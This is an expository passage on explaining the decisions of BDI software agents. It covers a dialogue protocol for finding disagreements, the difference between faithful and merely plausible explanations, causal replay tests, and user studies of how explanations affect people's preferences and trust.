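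Each party has a model of what the agent perceived, believed, selected and did at each moment. One party is normally the agent, whose model is the actual trace, and the other is a person. Each also keeps track of what the other has claimed so far. The parties have found a disagreement when one of these claims conflicts with the listener's own model. They may disagree about:

- what the agent perceived or believed;
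- which plans it has, and which of them take priority;
- which plan it selected, or what it did.

The agent runs a program in a small language called SimpleBDI. A plan consists of a condition, a priority, some belief changes and at most one action. The agent selects an applicable plan with the highest priority, choosing at random to break ties. The language has no separate goals or sequences of actions, so programmers represent goals as beliefs and split sequences into several plans. Dennis and Oren argue that most programs in richer languages such as Jason could be translated into this form, but they expect that making the resulting dialogues meaningful to users would be difficult.

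A dialogue starts with a question about why the agent did or did not do something, because an outsider can see only the agent's actions. The dialogue allows only certain replies.

| Move | Permitted replies |
|---|---|
| Ask why the agent did not do A | State that it did A, or ask why it should have |
| Ask why it did A | State that it did not do A, or name the plan that led to A |
| State that it selected plan P | Accept this, ask why, name a different plan for the same moment, or state that P is not among the agent's plans. If the parties have named two plans, one of them can also state which has priority. |
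| Ask why it selected P | State that it held each belief in P's condition, and since when |
| State that it held belief B over some period | Accept this, ask why, or state that it did not hold B for part of that period |
| State that it did not hold B | Accept this, or ask why |
| Ask why it did or did not hold B | Cite the percept or the plan that added or removed B |

Dennis and Oren's main example is a Mars rover that has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second location and drill for a sample there. The rover stops at the waypoint. A person asks why it did not make the second move at time 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The person names the plan for the second move, and when the rover asks why it would have selected that plan, they go through the plan's three conditions.

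| Condition | Person's model | Rover's model |
|---|---|---|
| The rover is at the waypoint | True from time 14 | The same |
| It has the goal of moving on | True from time 11 | The same |
| The terrain is safe | True from time 6 | False from time 15 |

The person asks about the last point, and the rover replies that at time 15 it perceived the terrain was no longer safe. The dialogue ends there, because the percept came from outside the program. Ex-Plan could have found the same event, but the person would not have learned that they were right about the other two conditions.

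The second example involves a disagreement about priorities. A robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. One day, the walls and the barrels are both due for inspection, and the robot goes to the barrels. A person asks why it did not inspect the wall. The person and the robot each state which plan they believe the robot selected. The person then says that the wall plan has priority, which ends the dialogue, but the two plans actually have equal priority. The robot can now identify the person's mistake, but the dialogue has no move for pointing it out, so the person leaves without an answer. Dennis and Oren regard this as easy to fix.

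Even then, the person would learn only that there was a tie, not why the robot chose the barrels. In the first version of the example, *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) puts the barrel plan first in the program, which gives it priority. The robot could have cited that priority as a reason.

### What the dialogue guarantees and what it assumes

Dennis and Oren prove that every move that needs a reply has a permitted one, and that every dialogue ends. Dialogues end because nobody may repeat a move and the "why" questions lead to earlier and earlier moments, until the parties reach a percept, a point of agreement or disagreement, or the start of the run.

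They also prove that if the parties' models differ about which action the agent took at some moment, there is a dialogue that reveals a difference in plans, priorities or percepts. Not every dialogue will do so. For instance, a party can reply to the first question by stating that the action did happen, which ends the discussion before either party has mentioned a plan. A single dialogue may also reveal only one of several disagreements, in which case the parties would have to update their models and start again.

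The parties may question claims they agree with, so permitted dialogues can be full of digressions. For people who want to find a disagreement, Dennis and Oren suggest asking "why" at every opportunity, but only about claims that conflict with their own model. They prove that a reply is still always possible under this strategy. Someone who wanted to confirm that two models matched would need to question much more.

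All of these results assume that both parties reason correctly from their own models. A person may know the rover's plans and percepts but forget one of its beliefs, or fail to notice that a plan was applicable. The dialogue has no way to detect such mistakes in the person's reasoning. Dennis and Oren list fallible participants as future work, and they have not yet tried the system with people. In the published examples, a second program plays the human, and Dennis and Oren chose these dialogues from a large number because they made intuitive sense.

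The approach also requires the person to have a detailed model of the program. A developer may have one, or could get one by running the program with the percepts they thought the agent had received. But the domestic robot's owner has never seen its plans. If the owner asked about the five beers, the robot would name plan p5, and the owner would probably reply that they know of no such plan. Under the rules, that reply ends the dialogue before either of them has mentioned the empty fridge.

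## When an explanation is faithful to the computation

Suppose the robot told its owner that it had ordered five beers because guests were coming. An owner who had invited guests might well be satisfied. But the robot placed the order because it no longer believed there was beer in the fridge, and nothing in its program concerns guests. Its answer is *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing, but not *faithful*, because the factor it cites played no part in the computation that produced the order.

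This distinction between faithful and plausible explanations follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that natural language processing researchers often confused the two properties. They trace the term "faithful" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues. One of their examples is a system that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Its training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, whether or not the text describes how the system made its decision. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a program's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning.

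Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn when to rely on the program, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how it reaches its answers. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Their argument applies to the robot's owner but not to its developer, who can read the seven plans and check the explanation against them.

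### Completeness and justification

A faithful explanation can leave things out. "I believed there was no beer in the fridge" is faithful even though it omits the owner's request and the trip to the fridge. Winikoff's standard of completeness is much more demanding, since it requires an explanation to include every earlier choice that mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be strictly faithful. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which makes it wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. Their argument fits neural networks, whose calculations may not correspond to anything people have words for. It is weaker for BDI agents. An explanation that cites one condition out of ten loses a lot of information, but that condition can still be exactly what the interpreter checked.

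An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it explains is unjustified. If a faulty sensor had reported an empty shelf, the robot's explanation would be faithful, but the order would still be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from reasons that explain it. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing counts in favour of it. A reason can also favour an action without explaining it. A corrupt finance minister might introduce a tax on sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she said that the tax would reduce child obesity, she would be giving a good reason for it, but not the reason she acted on.

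### Having a reason and acting on it

The philosopher Donald Davidson built an influential argument on the difference between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason, in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). People can have a reason to do something, and do it, but for another reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone thinks of two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may be acting on only one of them.

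Davidson proposed that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. In his account, a reason consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, someone wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. This desire and belief make flipping the switch reasonable, but they explain the action only if they also caused it. Davidson argued that nobody had a better account of what "because" means in such explanations.

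Philosophers still dispute Davidson's claim that people's reasons cause their actions. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that, to explain why someone acts on one reason and not another, Davidson would also need the idea that some reasons motivate more strongly than others. His opponents could use that idea too, without accepting that reasons are causes.

The difference is easier to see in a BDI agent. If Jo also had the goal of visiting a friend who works at the coffee shop, going there would serve both goals, and an explainer that searched Jo's memory for any reason to go might cite either. But if the step came from the plan for getting coffee, only the explanation about coffee is faithful. A trace that links each action to an intention shows which goal led to the step.

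### Four premises

Calling BDI agents explainable "by design" suggests that their architecture makes their explanations faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting any such claim untested. Their example is attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some input words more than others. Some researchers had treated these weights as explanations in themselves, until later papers cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning.

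For BDI agents, the argument has four premises:

1. The trace records what determined the agent's choice.
2. The explainer uses only the trace and the program.
3. Every factor the explainer cites made a difference to the action.
4. The wording preserves the meaning of those factors.

The main support for the first premise is that an interpreter like Winikoff's writes the trace as it runs, so the applicable plans it records are the ones it chose from. Some gaps in the trace, such as beliefs derived by rules, seem fixable. The most serious objection is that the trace may omit how the agent chose among those plans.

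### Two coffee agents with the same trace

Two versions of Jo have programs with the same plans in the same order: office, shop, kitchen. The *list agent* takes the first applicable plan. The *comparing agent* scores each applicable plan as its quality minus its cost and distance, and takes the highest-scoring one. The care robot in *No Pizza for You* also chooses by comparing totals, but with a different formula. The numbers here are only for illustration.

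| Option | Quality | Cost | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Shop | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ann is out, Jo has money and a staff card is available. Both agents go to the shop and leave the same trace:

```
call 1   get coffee              applicable plans: shop, kitchen
|-- act 2   go to the shop       succeeded
|-- act 3   pay                  succeeded
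`-- act 4   get coffee there     succeeded
```

If the goal of getting coffee is an ordinary choice node, the method of Winikoff and colleagues gives the same explanation for both agents: Jo had money, Ann was not in her office, and Jo preferred the shop to the kitchen. The preference is true of the comparing agent, which scored the shop 3 and the kitchen 1. But the list agent never checked quality, cost or distance. It went to the shop because the shop plan comes before the kitchen plan in the file, so the stated preference is false for that agent.

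Watching the agents in other situations does not help. The table gives the list agent's choice for every combination of the three beliefs.

| Ann in her office | Jo has money | Card available | List agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Office |
| Yes | Yes | No | Office |
| Yes | No | Yes | Office |
| Yes | No | No | Office |
| No | Yes | Yes | Shop |
| No | Yes | No | Shop |
| No | No | Yes | Kitchen |
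| No | No | No | None, so the goal fails |

The comparing agent makes the same choice as the list agent in all eight states, because its scores rank the options in the order of the list. The explanation wrongly attributes a preference to the list agent in the four states where at least two options are open, and reports no preference in the other four. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that researchers assess faithfulness separately for different regions of the input.

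A developer can tell the agents apart by changing the price. If the shop's cost rises from 4 to 7, its score falls to 0 and the comparing agent goes to the kitchen, while the list agent still goes to the shop. But a rise to only 5 would leave the shop ahead of the kitchen, and the developer might conclude that price was irrelevant. Even a rise to 7 changes the comparing agent's choice in only one of the eight states, the one in which Ann is out and Jo has both money and access to a card. The test also assumes that Jo still has enough money. If the shop plan required Jo to be able to afford the coffee, a large enough increase would change the list agent's choice too.

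Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same decisions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two coffee agents are a counterexample when prices are fixed, though arguably not when price counts as an input. A third agent would be a counterexample even then if it stored the right choice for every combination of beliefs and prices in a table. It would always act like the comparing agent without comparing anything, and no test of its behaviour would reveal this, so a developer would have to read the selection code to find out.

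A valuing, in Malle's sense, is an attitude and not just a pattern of choices. If "I preferred the shop" meant only that Jo would choose the shop when both options were open, it would be true of the list agent as well. But a listener who heard this would also expect Jo to care about a big rise in price, and would predict the list agent's behaviour wrongly.

The list agent can have a faithful explanation too. For a *sone* node, where the agent considers its options in a set order, Winikoff's 2026 method cites the failed conditions of the earlier options but no preferences. The explanation is then that Jo had money and Ann was not in her office, which is exactly what determined the list agent's choice. Faithfulness therefore depends on whether someone put the right type of node in the tree.

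### What the explainer adds

The second premise is that the explainer uses only the trace and the program. Winikoff's debugging answers satisfy it because the developer can look up every part of them in the trace. This gives them a large advantage over answers from a system that has learned to write convincing text.

The methods designed for users rely on more assumptions. Winikoff's goal-plan tree is an abstraction of the program, and someone has to make sure the two match. The explainer also infers some preferences from the choice itself. A tree can also have the plans in the right order and still misdescribe a run. In the run where Jo failed to borrow a card, for example, the program listed the kitchen plan first, and that plan was applicable. At a *sone* node, the method assumes the conditions of all earlier options were false, so the explanation for going to the shop would include that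 no staff card was available. But Jo had believed that one was available and had tried to get it.

Ex-Plan needs no separate tree, but it sometimes has to guess the foil plan. Davies and Esfandiari conclude that its explanations remain faithful to the BDI decision model, but they did not test this by changing the cited beliefs and rerunning the agents.

One reply is that these additions are few and easy to inspect. An explainer could label each factor with its source, so a developer could see that "Ann was not in her office" came from the trace and "I preferred the shop" came from an assumption about the tree. The assumption could still be wrong, but the developer would know to check it.

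### Whether a cited factor made a difference

The third premise is easy to test with the table of eight states. In the situation from the trace, either agent would go to the kitchen if Jo had no money or if Ann were in her office, so Jo's money and Ann's absence both made a difference. The staff card made no difference, because either agent would do the same thing without it.

The method of Winikoff and colleagues does not always pass this test. Suppose that Ann is out, Jo has money and there is no card. The explanation cites Ann's absence and the missing card, but both agents would have gone to the shop even if there had been a card.

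The method can be defended because the interpreter did rule out the kitchen for lack of a card. "There was no card" is therefore a good answer to "why not the kitchen?", even though the agent would have gone to the shop anyway. This defence holds for an interpreter that collects all the applicable plans before choosing, since it has to check for a card, but not for one that stops at the first applicable plan and so never checks the kitchen plan. An explainer with access to the order of the list, or to the scores, could leave the card out.

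A factor can also make a difference without being a reason. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) discusses Davidson's example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not choose to let go.

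Software can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose Jo's beliefs about money take so long to process that a timer interrupts the program and starts a default action, going to the shop. Without those beliefs, the program would finish in time and might select another option. A test that only compared actions would count the money as a reason for the trip. The developer could see the mistake in the trace, which would show no selection of the shop plan. So the developer needs to know both that a factor made a difference and that it did so through the selection of a plan.

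### Backup causes

The test gives a stranger result for the question "why did Jo get coffee?" Jo paid for the coffee, but without money Jo would still have got coffee from the kitchen, so the money made no difference to whether Jo got coffee. The kitchen was a *backup cause*, something that would have produced the outcome if the actual cause had not.

Backup causes are common in BDI programs because goals often have several plans. Winikoff's debugging method explains a goal's success through the plan that worked, so its explanation would include the money. The money would not count under a strict reading of his principle that a different choice must change the result, since Jo would have got coffee with or without it.

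Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* to deal with such cases. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a fact is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and if changing the fact would have prevented the outcome while some set of other facts stayed as they actually were. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. To apply the definition, one writes down how each fact depends on the others. For the list agent:

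```
office plan  = Ann is in
shop plan    = Ann is out and Jo has money
kitchen plan = Ann is out and Jo has no money and a card is available
coffee       = office plan or shop plan or kitchen plan
```

In the actual run, Jo did not use the kitchen plan. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Jo's money, Jo gets no coffee, so the money is a cause. The card is not a cause, because Jo gets coffee through the shop plan with or without it. A developer can run the same test by disabling the kitchen plan and then removing the money.

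The definition also counts Ann's absence as a cause of Jo's getting coffee. Jo did not use the office plan, and if that stays fixed while Ann is in, the shop and kitchen plans are ruled out too and Jo gets no coffee. Calling Ann's absence a cause seems odd, because Jo would also have got coffee if Ann had been in. A model that omits the office plan and lets Ann's presence lead directly to coffee avoids this result. The result therefore depends on which facts the modeller includes, and the most natural model of a BDI program, with an entry for every belief and every plan, gives the odd result.

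The definition also helps when either of two causes would be enough to produce a decision. Davies and Esfandiari's cleaning robot skipped the dining room when it believed that the room was crowded and not next. Changing only one of these beliefs would not have sent the robot there, so a developer who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Halpern's definition treats the two beliefs together as the cause.

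### Random choices

If the shop's cost is 6, the shop and the kitchen both score 1. Suppose the comparing agent breaks ties at random and goes to the shop. Jo's money and Ann's absence explain why the shop was among the best options, but only the random choice explains why the agent went there rather than to the kitchen.

Most programs produce random choices from a starting number called a seed. A different seed might have sent Jo to the kitchen, so the seed is a cause of the choice, but it is not a reason for it because it does not count in favour of the shop.

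Davidson noted that people who say they did something "for no reason" may mean only that they had no *further* reason. Jo went to the shop to get coffee, and had no further reason for choosing the shop over the kitchen. A faithful answer would be that both options scored the same and Jo picked one at random. The inspection robot in Dennis and Oren's dialogue had two plans of equal priority, so it could give the same kind of answer about why it went to the barrels.

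### Names and wording

The fourth premise is about translating program terms into English. Its best defence is that the simplest translations, such as the fixed phrases of a predicate dictionary, leave little room to add or change meaning. A language model that rewrites the answer has much more freedom to do so.

Even a fixed phrase can misstate the trace. The condition of the shop plan becomes "I had money", although the trace shows only that Jo believed this. Davidson points out that people often give a reason this way, stating what they believe without saying that they believe it. But if the belief is false, so is the sentence, and a visitor who knows that Jo's wallet was empty will think the explanation is wrong. "I believed I had money" would be true whether or not Jo had money.

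The names in the program are a harder problem. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for using names in their code that presupposed what the researchers had yet to show. He called these names *wishful mnemonics*. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" as two of his examples and recounts that McDermott thought such names misled the researchers themselves most of all. His remedy, quoted on the web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it did what the old name described.

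The domestic robot fails this test. A dictionary might translate its goal, `has(owner,beer)`, as "I wanted the owner to have a beer", but no plan checks whether the owner has one. When the fridge is empty, the goal counts as achieved once the robot has ordered beer, although the owner is still waiting. The robot would behave the same way if the goal were called G0034, and a developer would then have to describe the goal by what the plans do. "Deal with a request for beer" would be a more accurate description.

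Other names are more accurate. The robot adds `at(fridge)` when it perceives that it has arrived at the fridge, and uses it to choose between plans that move it there and plans that need it to be there already. So "I believed I was at the fridge" is a fair translation. Someone has to check each name this way, because an interpreter runs a program equally well whether its names are good or bad.

### Checks a developer can run

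Replaying a decision is the most direct check on whether the cited factors mattered:

1. Rebuild the agent's beliefs at the moment of the choice, run the selection again without changes, and confirm that the result is the same.
2. Change one of the cited factors and leave everything else as it was. The action should change, unless there is a backup or a second sufficient cause.
3. Keep the cited factors and vary the other beliefs. If the action changes, the explanation has left out something that matters.

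Jacovi and Goldberg describe similar tests for language-processing models, in which researchers erase the words an explanation marks as important, or keep only those words. For Jo's trip to the shop, the explanation "I had money and Ann was not in her office" passes both tests, because changing either factor changes the choice and adding or removing the card does not. The explanation "I had money" is faithful but incomplete, because it passes the first test but fails the second: Jo would have gone to the office if Ann had been in.

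The replay has to be repeatable, so the developer should fix any random seeds and give the agent the same percepts at the same times. Davies and Esfandiari wrote a small interpreter, MicroASL, partly because it is hard to supply scripted percepts in Jason without building an environment.

The developer must also decide where to make the change. Restoring the domestic robot's belief that beer is available, while leaving its belief that the stock is zero, puts the robot in a state that may never occur in practice. Changing the original percept avoids this, but it tests the combined effect of everything that followed from the percept. That is an advantage in the cleaning robot's case, because both beliefs that kept it out of the dining room would have been different without the news of heavy foot traffic.

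Testing each belief separately takes one run per belief. Testing every combination takes eight runs for Jo's three beliefs, but more than a million for twenty.

A second check is to log the selection rule, which may be the order of the plans, a priority or some other tie-breaker. The code that makes the choice should write this entry, with the values it used. The two coffee traces would then no longer be identical, because the list agent would record the position of the shop plan and the comparing agent would record the scores of 3 and 1.

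If the explainer uses a goal-plan tree, the developer should also compare the tree with the program. One way is to run both on the same belief states and count how often they choose the same option, a measure that Jacovi and Goldberg call *fidelity*. This would reveal a missing branch, or a condition that someone changed in the program but not in the tree. It would miss the error about the list agent's preferences, because a tree that ranks the options by score chooses the same option as the program in all eight states. To find that error, the developer has to read the selection function and confirm that the program compares the options wherever the tree reports a preference.

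## What experiments with people show

A developer can check whether an explanation is faithful without asking anyone's opinion. To find out what the explanation does for the person who receives it, researchers need experiments with people. These can measure four different things:

- *Preference*: which explanation people like best or find most useful.
- *Understanding*: whether people can say correctly why the agent acted, or predict what it will do in a new situation.
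- *Trust*: how willing people are to rely on the agent.
- *Appropriate trust*: whether people rely on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong.

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. An owner who hears that the robot ordered beer because guests were coming may like the answer and trust the robot more, but will predict its next order wrongly.

Harbers, Broekens and Winikoff all tested their own methods on people. *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compares two types of explanation from a robot, and *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) also reports a trial lasting several months. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) studies when people want a robot to explain itself and what it should tell them.

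| Study | People | Task | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues | 20 | Choose the most useful of four types of explanation | Preference |
| Broekens and colleagues | 30 | Rate explanations of a cooking agent | Preference |
| Kaptein and colleagues | 38 | Choose between a goal and a belief | Preference |
| Winikoff and colleagues, coffee survey | 109 | Rank five explanations | Preference |
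| Winikoff and Sidorenko, follow-up survey | 74 in the analysis of trust | Rank and rate five explanations | Preference, self-rated understanding, trust |
| Kaptein, long trial | 47 | Use a health app at home | Whether children followed suggestions |
| Wang and colleagues | 33 | Rate six explanations of a kitchen robot | Preference, wish for an explanation |
| Winikoff | 104 | Read six scenarios with or without explanations | Preference, self-rated understanding, trust |

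None of these studies measured appropriate trust, and the only evidence about understanding is people's own rating of it.

### Goals or beliefs

The early studies examined which part of the agent's reasoning an explanation should cite. Harbers and colleagues showed 20 trainees explanations of virtual characters' actions in a firefighting exercise and asked which explanations they found most useful. According to Winikoff and Sidorenko, the trainees hardly ever chose explanations that link an action to a later one.

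Broekens and colleagues tested three explanation patterns on their pancake-making agent, with ten people for each pattern. Each person rated the usefulness and naturalness of explanations for 11 actions. Explanations that cited the parent goal, the one directly above the action, were rated slightly higher on average, but for some actions people gave higher ratings to explanations that cited the next step. The participants also built their own explanations from the goal-plan tree, and every action seemed to need at least one item besides the parent goal. Each person saw only one pattern, so nobody compared the patterns directly, and each pattern's average for an action comes from ten people's ratings.

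Kaptein and colleagues ran their study at a camp for children with diabetes. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help an imaginary boy called Jimmy, such as telling him to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. It offered two explanations for each action, one based on a goal and the other on a belief. For the dextrose, the goal was to teach Jimmy how to cope with low blood sugar, and the belief was that he did not yet know how to correct it. The participants, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents, chose the explanation that best helped them understand each action.

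The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median adult for seven. Both groups chose goals significantly more often than chance, and adults chose them more often than children did (p = 0.042). Although the question mentioned understanding, the answers show only which explanation people felt was more helpful.

Other groups have preferred explanations based on beliefs. According to Kaptein, *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, compared three earlier studies. Firefighting experts and people who knew how to cook preferred goals, while people without firefighting experience preferred beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggested that expertise might explain the difference. This would fit the results from the camp, where the children and their parents knew a lot about diabetes.

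Wang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They described a kitchen robot to 33 students and staff from academic institutions. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups on the table. Participants rated six explanations from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| What the explanation cited | Mean rating |
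|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered to the decision | 4.38 |
| The same circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Explanations that gave a goal did almost as badly here as those that only named the action. A high-level goal such as clearing up the kitchen repeats what the user asked for, when the user needs to know that the dishwasher is closed and that the robot cannot open it while carrying cups. Kaptein's study used the goal directly above each action, which told participants what the action was for. Both results make sense if people prefer whichever factor they did not already know.

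Wang and colleagues also asked participants how surprising each action was and whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and the regression, as reported, does not adjust for repeated answers from the same person.

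Wang and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that decides when a robot should explain its actions. The robot keeps a list of the actions that a user would expect to follow each action. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list, so it explains each surprise only once. They ran the algorithm in Jason but did not test it on people, who might well be surprised by the same action twice.

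### Preferences as reasons

The studies by Harbers, Broekens, Kaptein and Wang compared beliefs, goals and planned steps, but left out valuings. Winikoff and colleagues included them in the coffee survey. They recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them into three groups. Each group read that Jo had got coffee in a different way, and ranked five explanations:

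1. A valuing and a belief, such as "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money".
2. A vague valuing alone, "This is the best possible coffee available".
3. A specific valuing alone, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's.
4. Beliefs alone.
5. The goal and the beliefs that made the action possible, in Harbers's style.

People ranked the specific valuing and the combination of valuing and belief above the other three explanations. The vague valuing came last except in the group that saw Jo go to the shop, which has the best coffee. In the published example, the combined explanation adds "I had no money" to the vague valuing, so one relevant belief seems to have been enough to make a poor explanation good.

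The follow-up survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko used a more surprising action. SAM, an imaginary phone assistant, buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Participants ranked five explanations that combined beliefs, goals, valuings and links in different ways. A link here is a statement that SAM bought the ticket so that the user could catch the bus. Participants preferred the explanation with valuings and beliefs.

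| Item added to the explanation | Effect on the odds that people preferred it |
|---|---|
| Valuing | Multiplied by 11 |
| Belief | Multiplied by 2.3 |
| Goal | Multiplied by 1.7 |
| Link | Reduced by about two-thirds |

These figures are less general than they look because they come from only five explanations. The figure for valuings comes from comparing one explanation that had valuings and beliefs with another that had only beliefs. The figure for goals comes from two explanations whose rankings did not differ significantly. Links appeared only in the longest explanation, and Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge that people may have disliked its length.

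SAM's valuing was also unusual because it concerned what mattered to the user, whereas Jo's valuings are about what Jo likes. SAM explained that the bus was faster than walking and that it believed speed mattered most to the user. People may have preferred this explanation because it showed concern for their priorities, and they might not like one based on the robot's own preferences as much.

Both surveys support including valuings in explanations when the agent really compares its options, but they don't show that people can tell when it does.

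Winikoff and Sidorenko also asked participants whether they trusted SAM because it could give relevant explanations. The answers correlated moderately (0.46) with participants' general trust in technology, which the survey measured before introducing SAM. But every participant had seen explanations, so the survey cannot show whether explanations changed their trust.

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

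Of these studies, only Winikoff's compares trust with and without explanations. He recruited adults through Prolific, a website for research participants, and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone.

After each scenario, participants said how much they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who received explanations also rated the quality of the explanations and how well they understood the decision. After each set of three scenarios, everyone completed a longer questionnaire about trust. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and chose between them.

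Winikoff received 161 responses. He removed 30 from people who failed at least one attention check, such as by agreeing that an autonomous system can hypnotise mice, and another 27 from people whose answers to the short and long trust questions did not match. The reported averages imply that, of the remaining 104 people, 34 had contrastive explanations, 35 had full ones and 35 had none. Excluding people for inconsistent answers about trust could bias the results, because if one type of explanation made people less consistent, the exclusions would have changed that group more than the others.

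The preferences varied by scenario.

| Action | Contrastive explanation | Which type people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| It mixes them by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| It flips a pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| The drone, low on battery, moves towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
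| It gives supplies to a first responder | It is with the responder and holding supplies that it has not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| It moves towards the depot | It is not at the depot and not holding the supplies | No significant preference, with opinion split |

Winikoff attributes the spatula result to a foil that participants did not have in mind, and the charging scenario seems to have the same problem. Its foil was charging the battery immediately, so the contrastive explanation leaves out the low battery, which most people would give as the reason. The preference results therefore depend partly on Winikoff's choice of foils, and don't show how people would respond if they had named the foil themselves.

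Trust followed a clearer pattern. The table gives the median for each group on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row. One passage gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and another reverses the two values. Either way, the group with full explanations had the lowest median for both systems.

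Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, with p = 0.009 for the robot and p = 0.042 for the drone. Both results remain significant after a standard correction for running two tests. Neither type of explanation led to significantly more trust than no explanation.

The advantage over full explanations may have little to do with contrast, because the full explanations were longer and often clumsy. For instance, the robot said both that it had not collected the ingredients and that it had not collected everything it needed. A fourth group given short, non-contrastive explanations would have shown whether brevity alone was enough.

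Two of the drone's full explanations also seem to contain a mistake. The drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the explanations gave its task as *guiding* the first responder. Software selected the factors for the explanations, and a person then put them into English. Any participant who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to trust the drone less.

The other measures gave weaker results. The two types of explanation did not differ significantly in perceived quality or in whether people thought the level of detail was right. People given contrastive explanations rated their understanding higher in only one scenario, where the robot mixed by hand. This difference could easily be due to chance, since it was one of six tests and had a p-value of 0.041. They were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two scenarios, but only the result for the first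 remains significant after correcting for six tests.

Agreeing with the statement "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision" is a poor test of understanding. Winikoff mentions a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues (2021), which found no significant difference in understanding between contrastive and ordinary "why" explanations. But people who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Participants in the BDI studies did not have to apply what they had learned to any comparable task.

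Surprisingly, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. This happened in the spatula and charging scenarios (p = 0.010 and 0.012). These p-values are corrected for comparing three groups but not for testing six scenarios. Correcting for the scenarios too raises both to about 0.06, so the finding is only suggestive.

The scenarios already contained almost everything that the explanations cited, so these results don't show that explanations are useless. Participants read that the robot had no mixer and then that it mixed by hand. Two of the groups then read that it did so because it had no mixer. The domestic robot's owner, by contrast, may not know that the fridge is empty. Most of the actions were also unsurprising, and Wang and colleagues found that people want explanations mainly when something surprises them.

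The study had about 35 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. People's general trust in technology correlated with their trust in the robot (0.52) and in the drone (0.38). This variation between individuals makes small effects of an explanation harder to detect.

### Whether people follow the agent's suggestions

Kaptein measured behaviour instead of ratings. For two and a half to three months, 48 Dutch and Italian children with type 1 diabetes used an app with an on-screen robot. When a child logged in during the second phase of the trial, the robot showed four activities, such as a quiz or a video, and recommended the one at the top. The app rotated each child through three conditions, in which the robot gave no explanation, cited a learning goal ("I want you to learn..."), or cited the goal in emotional terms ("It would make me happy if you learn...").

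The children followed 23% of the suggestions that came without an explanation, 7% of those with a plain explanation and 11% of those with an emotional one. When Kaptein combined the two types of explanation, the rate was 9%, significantly lower than 23% (p = 0.011). This analysis covered only 15 children, and the comparisons for each type were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

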